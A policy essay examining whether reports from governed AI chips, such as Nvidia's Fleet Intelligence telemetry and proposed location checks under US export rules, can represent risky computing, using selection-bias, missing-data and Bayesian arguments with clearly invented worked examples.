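# Whether data from governed AI chips can represent risky computing

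## What governed AI chips report, and which chips report today

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. A modern AI model needs far more than one chip, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in a data centre to form a cluster. Operators use clusters mainly for training, which produces a model from large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users. The largest clusters, on which companies train or run the most capable models, are called frontier clusters.

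Governments are interested in AI chips partly because hardware is easier to count than software. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips without a licence, and some lawmakers and researchers want chips to keep sending reports after they are sold. A governed chip has hardware, firmware or required software that reports on the chip or limits its use, for the benefit of a vendor, a regulator or a treaty body. An ungoverned chip sends no such reports, whatever its owner uses it for.

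The data comes only from the chips that report. A verifier (whoever reads the data) may want to use it to find risky compute, meaning undeclared large training runs, use by barred parties, or seriously harmful use. If people with something to hide prefer ungoverned chips, even a large amount of data from governed ones may show little except harmless work. This would be a selection effect, because whether computing appears in the data would depend on whether it is risky. One could conclude that the data misleads, argue that the gap hardly matters as long as the frontier clusters report, or try to measure the gap and correct for it. How good each reply is depends partly on what a governed chip sends out, who receives it, and how many chips send anything.

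### Location, user and workload

Proposals for governing chips come in three kinds, and each leaves a different record.

Location verification records where a chip is. The method that gets the most attention is the ping, in which the chip answers a message from a server at a known location. The delay sets a maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Extra delay, such as from congestion, can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The method works only if the chip itself answers, rather than another device, so location verification also needs some proof of the chip's identity. The resulting record contains the chip's identity, its rough area and a time.

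Licensing records permission to buy or use a chip. An export licence names a buyer and a destination before the chip ships, while an operating licence would still apply afterwards. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill that would require every advanced processor to check its licence before connecting. Such a system would record who holds each licence and which chips it covers, and a chip would fail the check if its owner's licence had lapsed.

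Workload metering records how hard a chip works, for how long, and how much data it exchanges with neighbouring chips. A verifier would hope to use these readings to distinguish a large training run, in which thousands of chips work in step for weeks, from a chatbot service, whose load is uneven.

A chip's location, its user and its workload are recorded separately because any one of them can change while the others stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a data centre in Malaysia holds 1,000 GPUs. In January a local bank rents them to detect fraud. In June the bank leaves, and the operator rents the same machines to the subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, which runs a chatbot on them. In September the subsidiary stops the chatbot and begins to train a new model. The user has changed once and the workload twice, but a perfect location record would show 1,000 chips in the same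 building all year.

Renting computing power abroad is ordinary business. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, describes Chinese firms that rent it from overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips instead of buying the chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a processor's location does not establish who is using its power. A location system can therefore catch diversion, which is the movement of legally sold chips to a place or user that the export rules forbid, when the chip itself moves, but not when only the tenant changes.

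### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most developed real case is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia offers free to the owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre chips. According to Nvidia's technical description, the operator uses ordinary Linux tools to install a small program, the host agent, on the server that holds the GPUs. The agent then streams telemetry (data about the chips and their host machine) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The telemetry includes power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between chips, error codes, and driver and firmware versions. The agent only reads data and cannot change any settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it sends.

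Nvidia says that the agent gathers only machine telemetry and state data. This appears to exclude the tenant's name and the program being run. Someone with the utilisation and network readings could reasonably guess whether a cluster is busy, and perhaps whether its chips are all working on one job. They would need other sources to learn what the job is for and who ordered it.

The service also performs attestation, which is cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and condition. The agent requests measurements of the running GPU's state, and the GPU signs them with an on-device certificate that traces back to an Nvidia master key. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which passes or fails them by comparing them with reference values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia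 chip is running unaltered firmware.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia hardware, which from oldest to newest are Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Much of the recent AI boom ran on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. Their reported identity depends on software in a machine that the owner controls. Hopper chips will still report well if the owner is honest, but the verifier has much less evidence to rely on if the owner is dishonest.

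The technical description mentions location only in the form of "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer has enrolled as being in the same place. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia has also developed software that estimates position from telemetry and network delay, and Infobae says that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. Voltgrid News, a trade site and not a strong source, gives the precision of this kind of estimate as about 20 miles at best in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and attributes the figure to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An estimate that precise would easily separate Malaysia from mainland China, but it would not reliably separate Singapore from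 the Malaysian data centres just across the strait or confirm that a chip is still in its declared building.

### From an optional tool to a condition of business

When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it presented it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to keep their machines running well, not as a tool for export control. It added that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 and described it in much the same way. The early users it named, Lambda and IREN, are cloud companies, and Lambda's chief scientist praised the alerts and the reports on failing parts.

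In November 2026, the purpose of Fleet Intelligence shifted towards export-control compliance. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated aim was to let these customers verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, audits them.

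The announcement gives no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. The announcement does not cover neoclouds inside the United States, and it does not mention the large general cloud companies or the firms, universities and governments that run their own chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at a hardware supplier with a hub in Malaysia said his company would gladly adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for GPUs. The prospect of getting more chips from Nvidia gives businesses a strong reason to enrol, unless they get their chips by other routes.

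Those other routes came up when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he conceded smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that he attributed this to "our customers' customers' customer". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a means to detect and prevent smuggling, but said that no company could stop smuggling alone. The two remarks are consistent, because Nvidia can impose conditions on the neocloud it supplies but has much less control over a buyer three sales further on.

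Nvidia also sends people to inspect chips, and will continue to, though they can count only the chips the owner lets them see. Tom's Hardware quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had studied all the deployments of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for suspected diversion, and "counted every one" of the GPUs. At the hearing he said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were obstructed. Huang says that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

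### Why 100,000 GPUs is not a coverage rate

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. It is tempting to turn this into coverage, the share of all relevant chips, or of all computing capacity, that reports. The sum would be simple:

coverage = GPUs that report ÷ all relevant GPUs

Nvidia's statement gives only the numerator for the share of chips that report. The denominator has to count the same kind of chip on the same date, and it could include every Nvidia data-centre GPU in the world, only those outside the United States, or only those held by foreign neoclouds. The 100,000 GPUs could be a large share of the last group and a tiny share of the first. Nvidia's technical description mentions "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" that the company runs in its own cloud service, so the fleet under Fleet Intelligence appears to be smaller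 than one that Nvidia operates itself.

Nvidia's figure counts chips, while outside estimates of the world's stock of AI chips usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak performance on 8-bit numbers, a short, low-precision format common in AI. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, about 4,500 trillion, so one B200 is about 2.3 H100e. For illustration, 100,000 covered GPUs would amount to 100,000 H100e if all were H100s, and roughly 230,000 H100e if all were B200s. Nvidia has not published the mix. If all the covered GPUs were B200s, dividing the raw count by a world total in H100e would understate their share by more than half. The same mismatch will affect any coverage figure that starts from Nvidia's count.

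Even a correct rate would not show how many of the 100,000 can attest, how many are abroad, or how many belong to owners who enrolled by choice. Most presumably belong to such owners until the requirement of 30 November takes effect.

### What American law asks for

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exported advanced chips to carry a mechanism for detecting diversion. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports a dispute over whether this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

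The Chip Security Act defines a mechanism rather loosely. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections give an owner time to move things before the inspectors arrive. The objection seems right. Tom's Hardware describes a relevant case, an alleged scheme around the server maker Super Micro in which the participants used dummy server shells and shipped the real hardware onward after inspections. Infobae reports that pings are the hardest option to evade, and that CSET concluded in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest. The bill permits pings but does not require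 them. It would also not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

The bill applies the duty to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Chips that never leave the United States would be exempt, and those already abroad would seem to be covered only when they are next re-exported or transferred. By 4 December 2026, the bill had cleared the last known obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had agreed to include it with minimal changes, after House and Senate leaders had done the same. Congress had not yet voted on the package, which has passed every year for half a century.

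The Chip Security Act mainly concerns where chips are. A separate US rule, BIS's interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns who uses them. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

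That unit is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains. The threshold also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it just by spreading one customer across several of them.

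The rule comes close to the invented Malaysian case, because chips already in place can need an authorisation if the operator later starts providing the restricted access, even if nobody moves them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. The evidence for all this consists of documents. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and to treat a refusal to supply this information as a warning sign. The rule considers workload only in an exclusion for access that serves nothing but a qualifying commercial recommender system (software that picks which products or videos to show people), which a company claims by filing with BIS.

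The chip's telemetry and the tenant's name are held separately, so someone has to match them. Nvidia has promised to implement the rule worldwide, and has reportedly told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services with customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware. Power and temperature readings could not show whether a provider meets that threshold.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such sales. The Standard still listed the bill among lawmakers' proposals in December 2026. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

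### The chips that send nothing

Chips go ungoverned for several reasons, most of them innocent. Older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, predate the generations that Fleet Intelligence supports. American vendors and regulators have no control over Chinese designs such as Huawei's Ascend line. The number of diverted chips is disputed, and their new owners are unlikely to install the agent. Nvidia's service also doesn't cover other vendors' chips, including AMD's GPUs and the processors Google designs for its own data centres, though their owners may monitor them themselves. Finally, some owners of modern Nvidia chips haven't enrolled because nobody has required them to, and these may well include some of the large American cloud companies that hold much of the world's stock. Because Fleet Intelligence has no data on any of these chips, its data can't distinguish a smuggler from a university with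 an old cluster.

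## The case that governed-chip data would mislead

The case against relying on governed-chip data is that ungoverned chips are probably not a random sample of the world's stock. If they were, a verifier could study governed chips, assume that the rest do much the same, and be roughly right. But people choose which chips to buy, rent and run based on what they want them for. Someone planning an undeclared training run has a reason to prefer a chip that sends no telemetry, while a bank that wants to detect fraud mostly doesn't care whether its chips send any.

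Even if every reporting chip attested correctly and every utilisation figure were exact, the data would still mislead the verifier because it leaves out the chips that don't report.

Published work often comes close to this argument but seldom states it in full. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers' usage and billing records do not cover computers that organisations run on their own premises, and that no one has tested how complete provider reporting is when people try to avoid it. Ansari also warns that proposals which ignore such people could create "a false sense of security". Supporters of governed chips concede part of the point when they ask for more than telemetry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued for on-chip mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), but said that they would need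 some way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where required. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses a proposed device for checking compliance on the chip itself, calls for a registry that also lists relevant chips without the device. *The Closing Window* (2026) places monitoring after states have consolidated their AI chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor. There seem to be no published figures for how misleading the chips' reports would be without those other measures, so the worked examples here use invented figures.

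### Two routes to an ungoverned chip

Risky compute can end up on ungoverned chips because of what people buy or because of how they use what they already own.

On the first route, a risky user buys or rents chips that do not report. The user may not be trying to avoid monitoring. For example, a Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips may use Huawei chips or diverted Nvidia ones. The export rules therefore help cause risky use by barred parties to be missing from the data. The main exception is a barred party that rents from an enrolled neocloud, whose chips do report, though without the tenant's name.

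The second route uses hardware the firm already owns. Suppose a firm has 10,000 B200s, all enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, and 6,000 A100s, which are too old to enrol. It runs its chatbot on the B200s and a training run it would rather not declare on the A100s. Nvidia receives accurate data about the B200s and none about the training run. The run takes longer and uses more electricity because the A100s are slower, so this route suits jobs that fit on a firm's spare hardware. But the firm can make the switch in an afternoon, whereas a new cluster takes months to order and install.

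A buyer who goes entirely to ungoverned chips is missing from the list of enrolled owners, and someone with sales records might notice. But the firm with both kinds is on the list, and its coverage is the same before and after the switch. A verifier would need to know about the 6,000 A100s to see that the firm could switch, which is a good argument for a registry that includes ungoverned chips. Without one, a verifier can learn about the 10,000 B200s from a clean record, but very little about the firm as a whole.

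A firm might also make the same switch for an innocent reason, such as keeping a commercially valuable project out of data that goes to its supplier. The second route therefore removes sensitive jobs in general, including the risky ones.

### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians distinguish gaps in data that can be ignored from gaps that cannot. The distinction goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, and *Asymptotic based bootstrap approach for matched pairs with missingness in a single-arm* (2019) gives the modern version. Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the data. They are missing at random if that chance may depend only on observed values. They are missing not at random if it depends on the unseen values themselves.

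The term "missing at random" is confusing because such data may be missing for very systematic reasons. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's paper never mentioned "missing completely at random", and that many later authors gave "missing at random" a stronger meaning than he did.

Suppose a verifier knows the age, country and vendor of every cluster, but knows the workload only of those that report. If a software fault stopped the agent on a random one in twenty servers, the workloads would be missing completely at random. If European owners enrolled less often than Asian ones, but enrolment within each region had nothing to do with workload, they would be missing at random. The verifier could then use the European clusters that report to estimate the workloads of those that do not. Now suppose that, among clusters of the same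 age, country and vendor, those doing undeclared training are more likely to stay out. The workloads are then missing not at random, and comparing similar clusters will not recover them, because the clusters that stay out differ in their workloads, which the verifier cannot see.

According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), Rubin's condition is the weakest simple one under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct conclusions. It can't be tested, because a test would have to compare the workloads of reporting and non-reporting clusters, and the verifier has no data on the non-reporting ones. No amount of telemetry from governed chips would fix this. Rubin recommended modeling the process that causes the gaps, which here means asking which operators don't report and why.

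Even if data were missing at random, the verifier would have no reports from older chips such as A100s and would have to guess their use from that of newer chips.

### How far Akerlof's lemons fit

Economists call a related problem adverse selection, and the classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and so does the price, so owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too. In the extreme case, no cars are sold. Akerlof sees the same process in medical insurance, where the people most eager to buy at a high premium are those who expect to need it. He also quotes a textbook's remark that adverse selection can arise wherever people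 are free to buy or not.

AI chips resemble Akerlof's used-car market in that the user knows the workload and the verifier does not, and many owners are still free to enrol or stay out. But a verifier sees clusters that are less risky than average because risky ones stay out of the governed group, whereas a used-car buyer sees cars that are worse than average because lemons crowd into the market. A closer parallel is Akerlof's remark that group insurance picks out the healthy, because people generally need adequate health to hold a job. Judging a nation's health from those policies alone would therefore give too optimistic a picture.

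The downward spiral in Akerlof's model does not apply to governed chips, because it depends on a price that falls with the average quality of the cars on sale. Nobody pays a price for enrolment that depends on how risky the other enrolled clusters are, so a fraud-detecting bank has no reason to leave when the risky ones do. Akerlof's model supports the claim that the governed group would be unrepresentative, but not that it would collapse.

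Some economic theory even suggests that owners will readily enrol their chips. Autor's lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004) describe a "full disclosure principle", roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. Suppose the owners of paintings can get a free and credible appraisal. Those with the best paintings get one. Buyers conclude that the unappraised paintings are worse and offer less for them, which gives owners of the next-best paintings a reason to get an appraisal too, and so on until almost everyone has disclosed. If enrolling a chip were free and staying out attracted suspicion, harmless owners might enrol for the same reason, and the few who stayed out would reveal that they had something to hide.

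But disclosure usually burdens the owner, and this deters some people from disclosing. In Autor's example, when an appraisal costs $5,000, nobody appraises a painting worth less than $10,000 to its owner. Enrolling a cluster takes effort and reduces privacy for some owners, and an A100 cluster can't be enrolled at all. Some harmless clusters will therefore stay unenrolled, so a verifier can't treat a cluster's absence as proof that its owner is hiding something.

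### One thousand clusters

Suppose the world has 1,000 clusters, of which 20 are risky. Each cluster uses either only governed chips or only ungoverned ones. Of the harmless clusters, 95 per cent are governed, but only 40 per cent of the risky ones are. The verifier correctly classifies every cluster that reports.

| | Governed | Ungoverned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless clusters | 931 | 49 | 980 |
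| Risky clusters | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |
| Share that is risky | 0.9% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

The verifier sees 8 risky clusters in 939, or 0.9 per cent, when the true share is 2 per cent. The estimate is less than half the true share, even though coverage is almost 94 per cent, because most of the risky clusters are in the small group that sends no data. About one in five clusters in that group is risky.

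The size of the error follows from a simple relation:

share seen as risky = true share × (coverage of risky clusters ÷ coverage of all clusters)

Here that is 2 per cent × (40 ÷ 93.9), or 0.85 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the invented figure of 40 per cent. If governed chips made up 90 per cent of the risky clusters, the verifier would see 18 in 949, or 1.9 per cent, and the data would mislead it very little. Evidence about real users is needed to tell whether they avoid governed chips as strongly as the 40 per cent figure implies.

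The relation also shows why raising coverage can fail to make the data more representative. Suppose Nvidia persuades every remaining owner of a harmless cluster to enrol. Coverage rises from 93.9 to 98.8 per cent, but the verifier now sees 8 risky clusters in 988, or 0.8 per cent, which is slightly further from the true share than before. The ungoverned group has shrunk to 12 clusters, all of them risky, which is a great help, but only to a verifier who knows those clusters exist.

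### Bounds without assumptions about the missing clusters

A cautious verifier could avoid guessing what the ungoverned clusters do and work out only what the data rule out. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys in which some people do not answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that missing answers generally prevent an exact estimate without untestable assumptions, but that analysts can still calculate bounds.

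The derivation is short. The overall share of risky clusters has a part from each group:

true share = (risky share of governed × coverage) + (risky share of ungoverned × share ungoverned)

The verifier has seen that 8 in 1,000 clusters, or 0.8 per cent, are both governed and risky. It also knows that 61 in 1,000, or 6.1 per cent, are ungoverned, but not how many of those are risky. If none are, the total share of risky clusters is 0.8 per cent. If all 61 are, it is 69 in 1,000, or 6.9 per cent. The true share, 2 per cent, lies between these bounds. The gap between them is 6.1 percentage points, the same as the ungoverned share, so collecting more detail from the governed clusters would not narrow it.

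That 6.1-point range is narrow compared with some results from the same method, but wide for counting risky clusters. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the method early in the pandemic, when Illinois had tested about 0.5 per cent of its people, and found bounds more than 99 points apart without further assumptions. Risky clusters are rare, however, so even a 6.1-point range leaves the upper bound more than eight times the lower one. A government might leave 8 risky clusters to its ordinary investigators but treat 69 as an emergency.

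Manski and Molinari narrowed their range by also assuming that people who got tested were at least as likely to be infected as people who did not. This was plausible because testing sites mostly required symptoms or contact with a known case, and it lowered the upper bound for Illinois to about 52 per cent. The chip verifier can't make the equivalent assumption, that governed clusters are at least as likely to be risky as ungoverned ones, because the selection works in the opposite direction. Assuming instead that ungoverned clusters are at least as likely to be risky raises the lower bound from 0.80 to 0.85 per cent and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

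The upper bound would fall if the verifier could limit how strong the selection is. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recalculates upper bounds on COVID-19 prevalence under progressively tighter limits on selection. But a limit that is too tight can exclude the true share. If the chip verifier assumed that ungoverned clusters were at most ten times as likely to be risky as governed ones, the upper bound would fall to 1.3 per cent. The true share would be above that bound, because the ungoverned clusters in the example are 23 times as likely to be risky.

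Even Manski's bounds assume that the verifier knows there are 1,000 clusters and classifies the governed ones correctly. A verifier who does not know that some of the 61 exist cannot count them in the upper bound.

### What a clean record is worth

In many uses of governed chips, a verifier wants to know whether a single firm or country is keeping to the rules. The evidence is usually a clean record, meaning that the firm's or country's governed chips reported and nothing looked wrong.

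Bayes' rule gives the value of such evidence. It is easiest to state in odds, so that a 90 per cent chance of compliance is odds of 9 to 1:

new odds of compliance = old odds × (chance of a clean record if the firm complies ÷ chance of a clean record if it violates)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 makes compliance much more credible, while a ratio of 1 doesn't change the verifier's estimate. A firm that complies will nearly always have a clean record, so the ratio depends almost entirely on how often a violator would have one too.

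Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud environments. Suppose, generously, that a monitor catches 95 per cent of violations on governed chips and never raises a false alarm. If all violations take place on those chips, a violator has a 5 per cent chance of a clean record and a compliant firm always has one, so the likelihood ratio is 20. A verifier who first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the firm was violating can lower that to about 0.6 per cent after seeing a clean record.

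Now suppose a violator would use governed chips in only one case in ten. The monitor catches 95 per cent of those cases, so a violator has a clean record 90.5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a clean record lowers the suspicion from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

A better monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every violation on governed chips, the suspicion would still be about 9.1 per cent. Monitoring for longer would hardly help either, because a violator using ungoverned chips in January will probably still be using them in December. Twelve clean monthly records from such a firm are therefore not twelve independent pieces of evidence, and the likelihood ratio cannot rise above 1.11 however long the clean records continue.

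Manski and Molinari discuss a confusion about medical tests that could easily occur with chip data. The share of infected people whom a test misses is not the same as the chance that a person with a negative result is infected. Similarly, a chip vendor might truthfully say that its monitor misses only 5 per cent of violations on enrolled chips, and a minister might wrongly conclude that an enrolled firm with a clean record has only a 5 per cent chance of violating the rules.

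The selection argument challenges the inference that there are no violations because none were found. It barely reduces the value of violations that are found. If a governed cluster in a forbidden country answers a ping, or a cluster shows every sign of an undeclared training run, the verifier has strong evidence regardless of what happens on other chips.

### When detected violations fall

The same weakness affects trends. Suppose that in the first year the verifier finds the 8 governed risky clusters from the earlier example, and the government fines their owners. In the second year the verifier finds only 4. The fines may have worked, leaving 10 risky clusters in the world, with the governed share still at 40 per cent. Or there may still be 20, with only 20 per cent governed. The total may even have risen to 30, with 26 on ungoverned chips.

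A fine gives people a reason to stop violating the rules and a reason to leave the governed group, so a government should expect some of both. It can't tell how much of each is happening from the number of detected violations, and overall coverage is not much better as a guide. If four risky clusters left and nothing else changed, the governed group would shrink from 939 clusters to 935. If firms with both governed and ungoverned chips moved their risky jobs to the ungoverned ones, the group would not shrink at all.

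*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers. It also recommended that government work with providers and the AI industry to watch how AI development changes in response. For chips, that would mean watching the ungoverned ones too. A verifier who looked only at governed-chip data could easily report that the rules had worked when they had not.

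### Scaling up to the world's computing capacity

A verifier might also want to estimate how all the world's AI chips are used. In a second invented example, the world has 20 million H100e of capacity, of which 19 million is covered by reporting. Undeclared training takes up 0.1 per cent of the covered capacity and 20 per cent of the remaining million.

The governed chips then do 19,000 H100e of undeclared training and the ungoverned chips do 200,000, for a total of 219,000. The verifier sees only the 19,000. To allow for the missing million H100e, it would naturally assume that this capacity is used like the rest. It would then estimate undeclared training at 0.1 per cent of 20 million, or 20,000 H100e, which is about one eleventh of the true total.

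In this example, governed chips hold 95 per cent of the world's computing capacity. A verifier who ignored the ungoverned chips would put total capacity at 19 million H100e, an error of only 5 per cent. But more than 90 per cent of the undeclared training takes place on the ungoverned chips.

Common uses come out much better. Suppose that 60 per cent of the reporting capacity does inference, and that none of the missing million does. The true amount is 11.4 million H100e and the scaled-up estimate is 12 million, so even this extreme difference between the two groups produces an error of only about 5 per cent. A single rule covers both cases:

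error in the estimated share = share of capacity that does not report × difference between the two groups

With 5 per cent of capacity missing, the error cannot exceed 5 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for a use that takes up 60 per cent of the world's chips. But undeclared training takes up only about 1.1 per cent in the example, and the scaled-up estimate misses one percentage point of that. Governed-chip data could therefore give good estimates of total capacity, the balance between training and inference, or average utilisation, and still be badly wrong about the rare uses that matter most to a verifier.

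### Owners with harmless reasons

Plenty of owners, however, avoid monitoring for reasons unrelated to risk, and some of the best evidence for this comes from critics of chip tracking. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, points out that many data centres sit behind firewalls with little or no internet access, and that some operators deliberately cut them off from outside networks for security. The largest cloud companies also seldom run all their chips at once. CSIS concludes that a missing signal doesn't reliably indicate diversion or tampering.

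Some supporters of monitoring would deliberately leave out lower-risk chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends monitoring only the highest-risk hardware, partly to protect privacy, even though this would leave "the vast majority of computational resources unmonitored".

The reply is a good defence of the owners but a much weaker defence of the data. Even in the first example, 49 of the 61 ungoverned clusters are harmless, so anyone who suspected them all would be wrong four times out of five. Suppose another 300 harmless owners drop out because they dislike sending telemetry to a vendor. The ungoverned group grows to 361 clusters, and its risky share falls from about 20 per cent to 3.3 per cent. But the group still contains the same 12 risky clusters, and the verifier still sees only 8 of the 20 risky clusters in total.

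The share of governed clusters that is risky rises from 0.9 to 1.25 per cent, closer to the true share, because so many harmless clusters have left the governed group. If harmless owners stayed out as often as risky ones, the bias would disappear. But the verifier cannot know when that has happened, and Manski's upper bound also rises, from 6.9 to 36.9 per cent. A firm's clean record is no stronger as evidence than before, since its value depends on where a violator would work, and harmless owners do not change that by dropping out. An investigator looking for the 12 risky clusters must now search among 361.

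Tracking requirements might themselves add harmless computing to the ungoverned group. CSIS reports that critics warn customers in important markets may switch to non-US suppliers that seem more neutral. For example, a government might move its hospitals' computing to such a supplier to keep an American company from receiving the telemetry. It would have done nothing wrong, but the investigator would have one more cluster to rule out.

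## The case that the gap matters little while the largest clusters report

Many people in AI policy would say that the investigator doesn't need to rule out the hospitals' cluster. In their view, the gravest risks come from the most capable AI models, which need very large clusters, and these are few, expensive and easy to see. If every one of them reports, a verifier can ignore most other chips, and it hardly matters which of those are governed.

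Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out most of this reasoning in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They think governing computing power makes the most sense where the risk comes from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models". They would exclude small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why models trained with more compute should tend to be more dangerous. The number of operations used to train a model correlates with how few errors it makes on test data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with the harm it could cause. Because these correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination. A crude filter is enough for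 that purpose if few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

Later work mostly keeps the same scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on clusters as powerful as thousands of high-end chips, because checking smaller ones could mean intruding into consumer hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

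This reasoning was not a response to the selection argument, but it can be used to answer it. The error in the verifier's estimate depends on the share of risky compute that is governed. If most of the serious risk is in frontier clusters, and all of those clusters report, that share is high even if risky users avoid governed chips everywhere else.

### A census instead of a sample

An analyst with a sample has to estimate what the missing members of the group are like, and a selection effect can make that estimate wrong. A census covers every member, so the analyst has nothing to estimate and doesn't need the members to resemble anything outside the group, but the census fails if it misses a member.

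The European Union already regulates online platforms this way. Heim and Koessler note that its Digital Services Act requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks it poses. Regulators don't have to infer what small platforms do from what the large ones report.

For large AI clusters, the list would be short. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Those chips could form at most 200 clusters of 100,000 H100e, 2,000 clusters of 10,000 H100e, or 1.25 million clusters of 16 H100e. An inspectorate could visit 200 sites in a year, but not 1.25 million.

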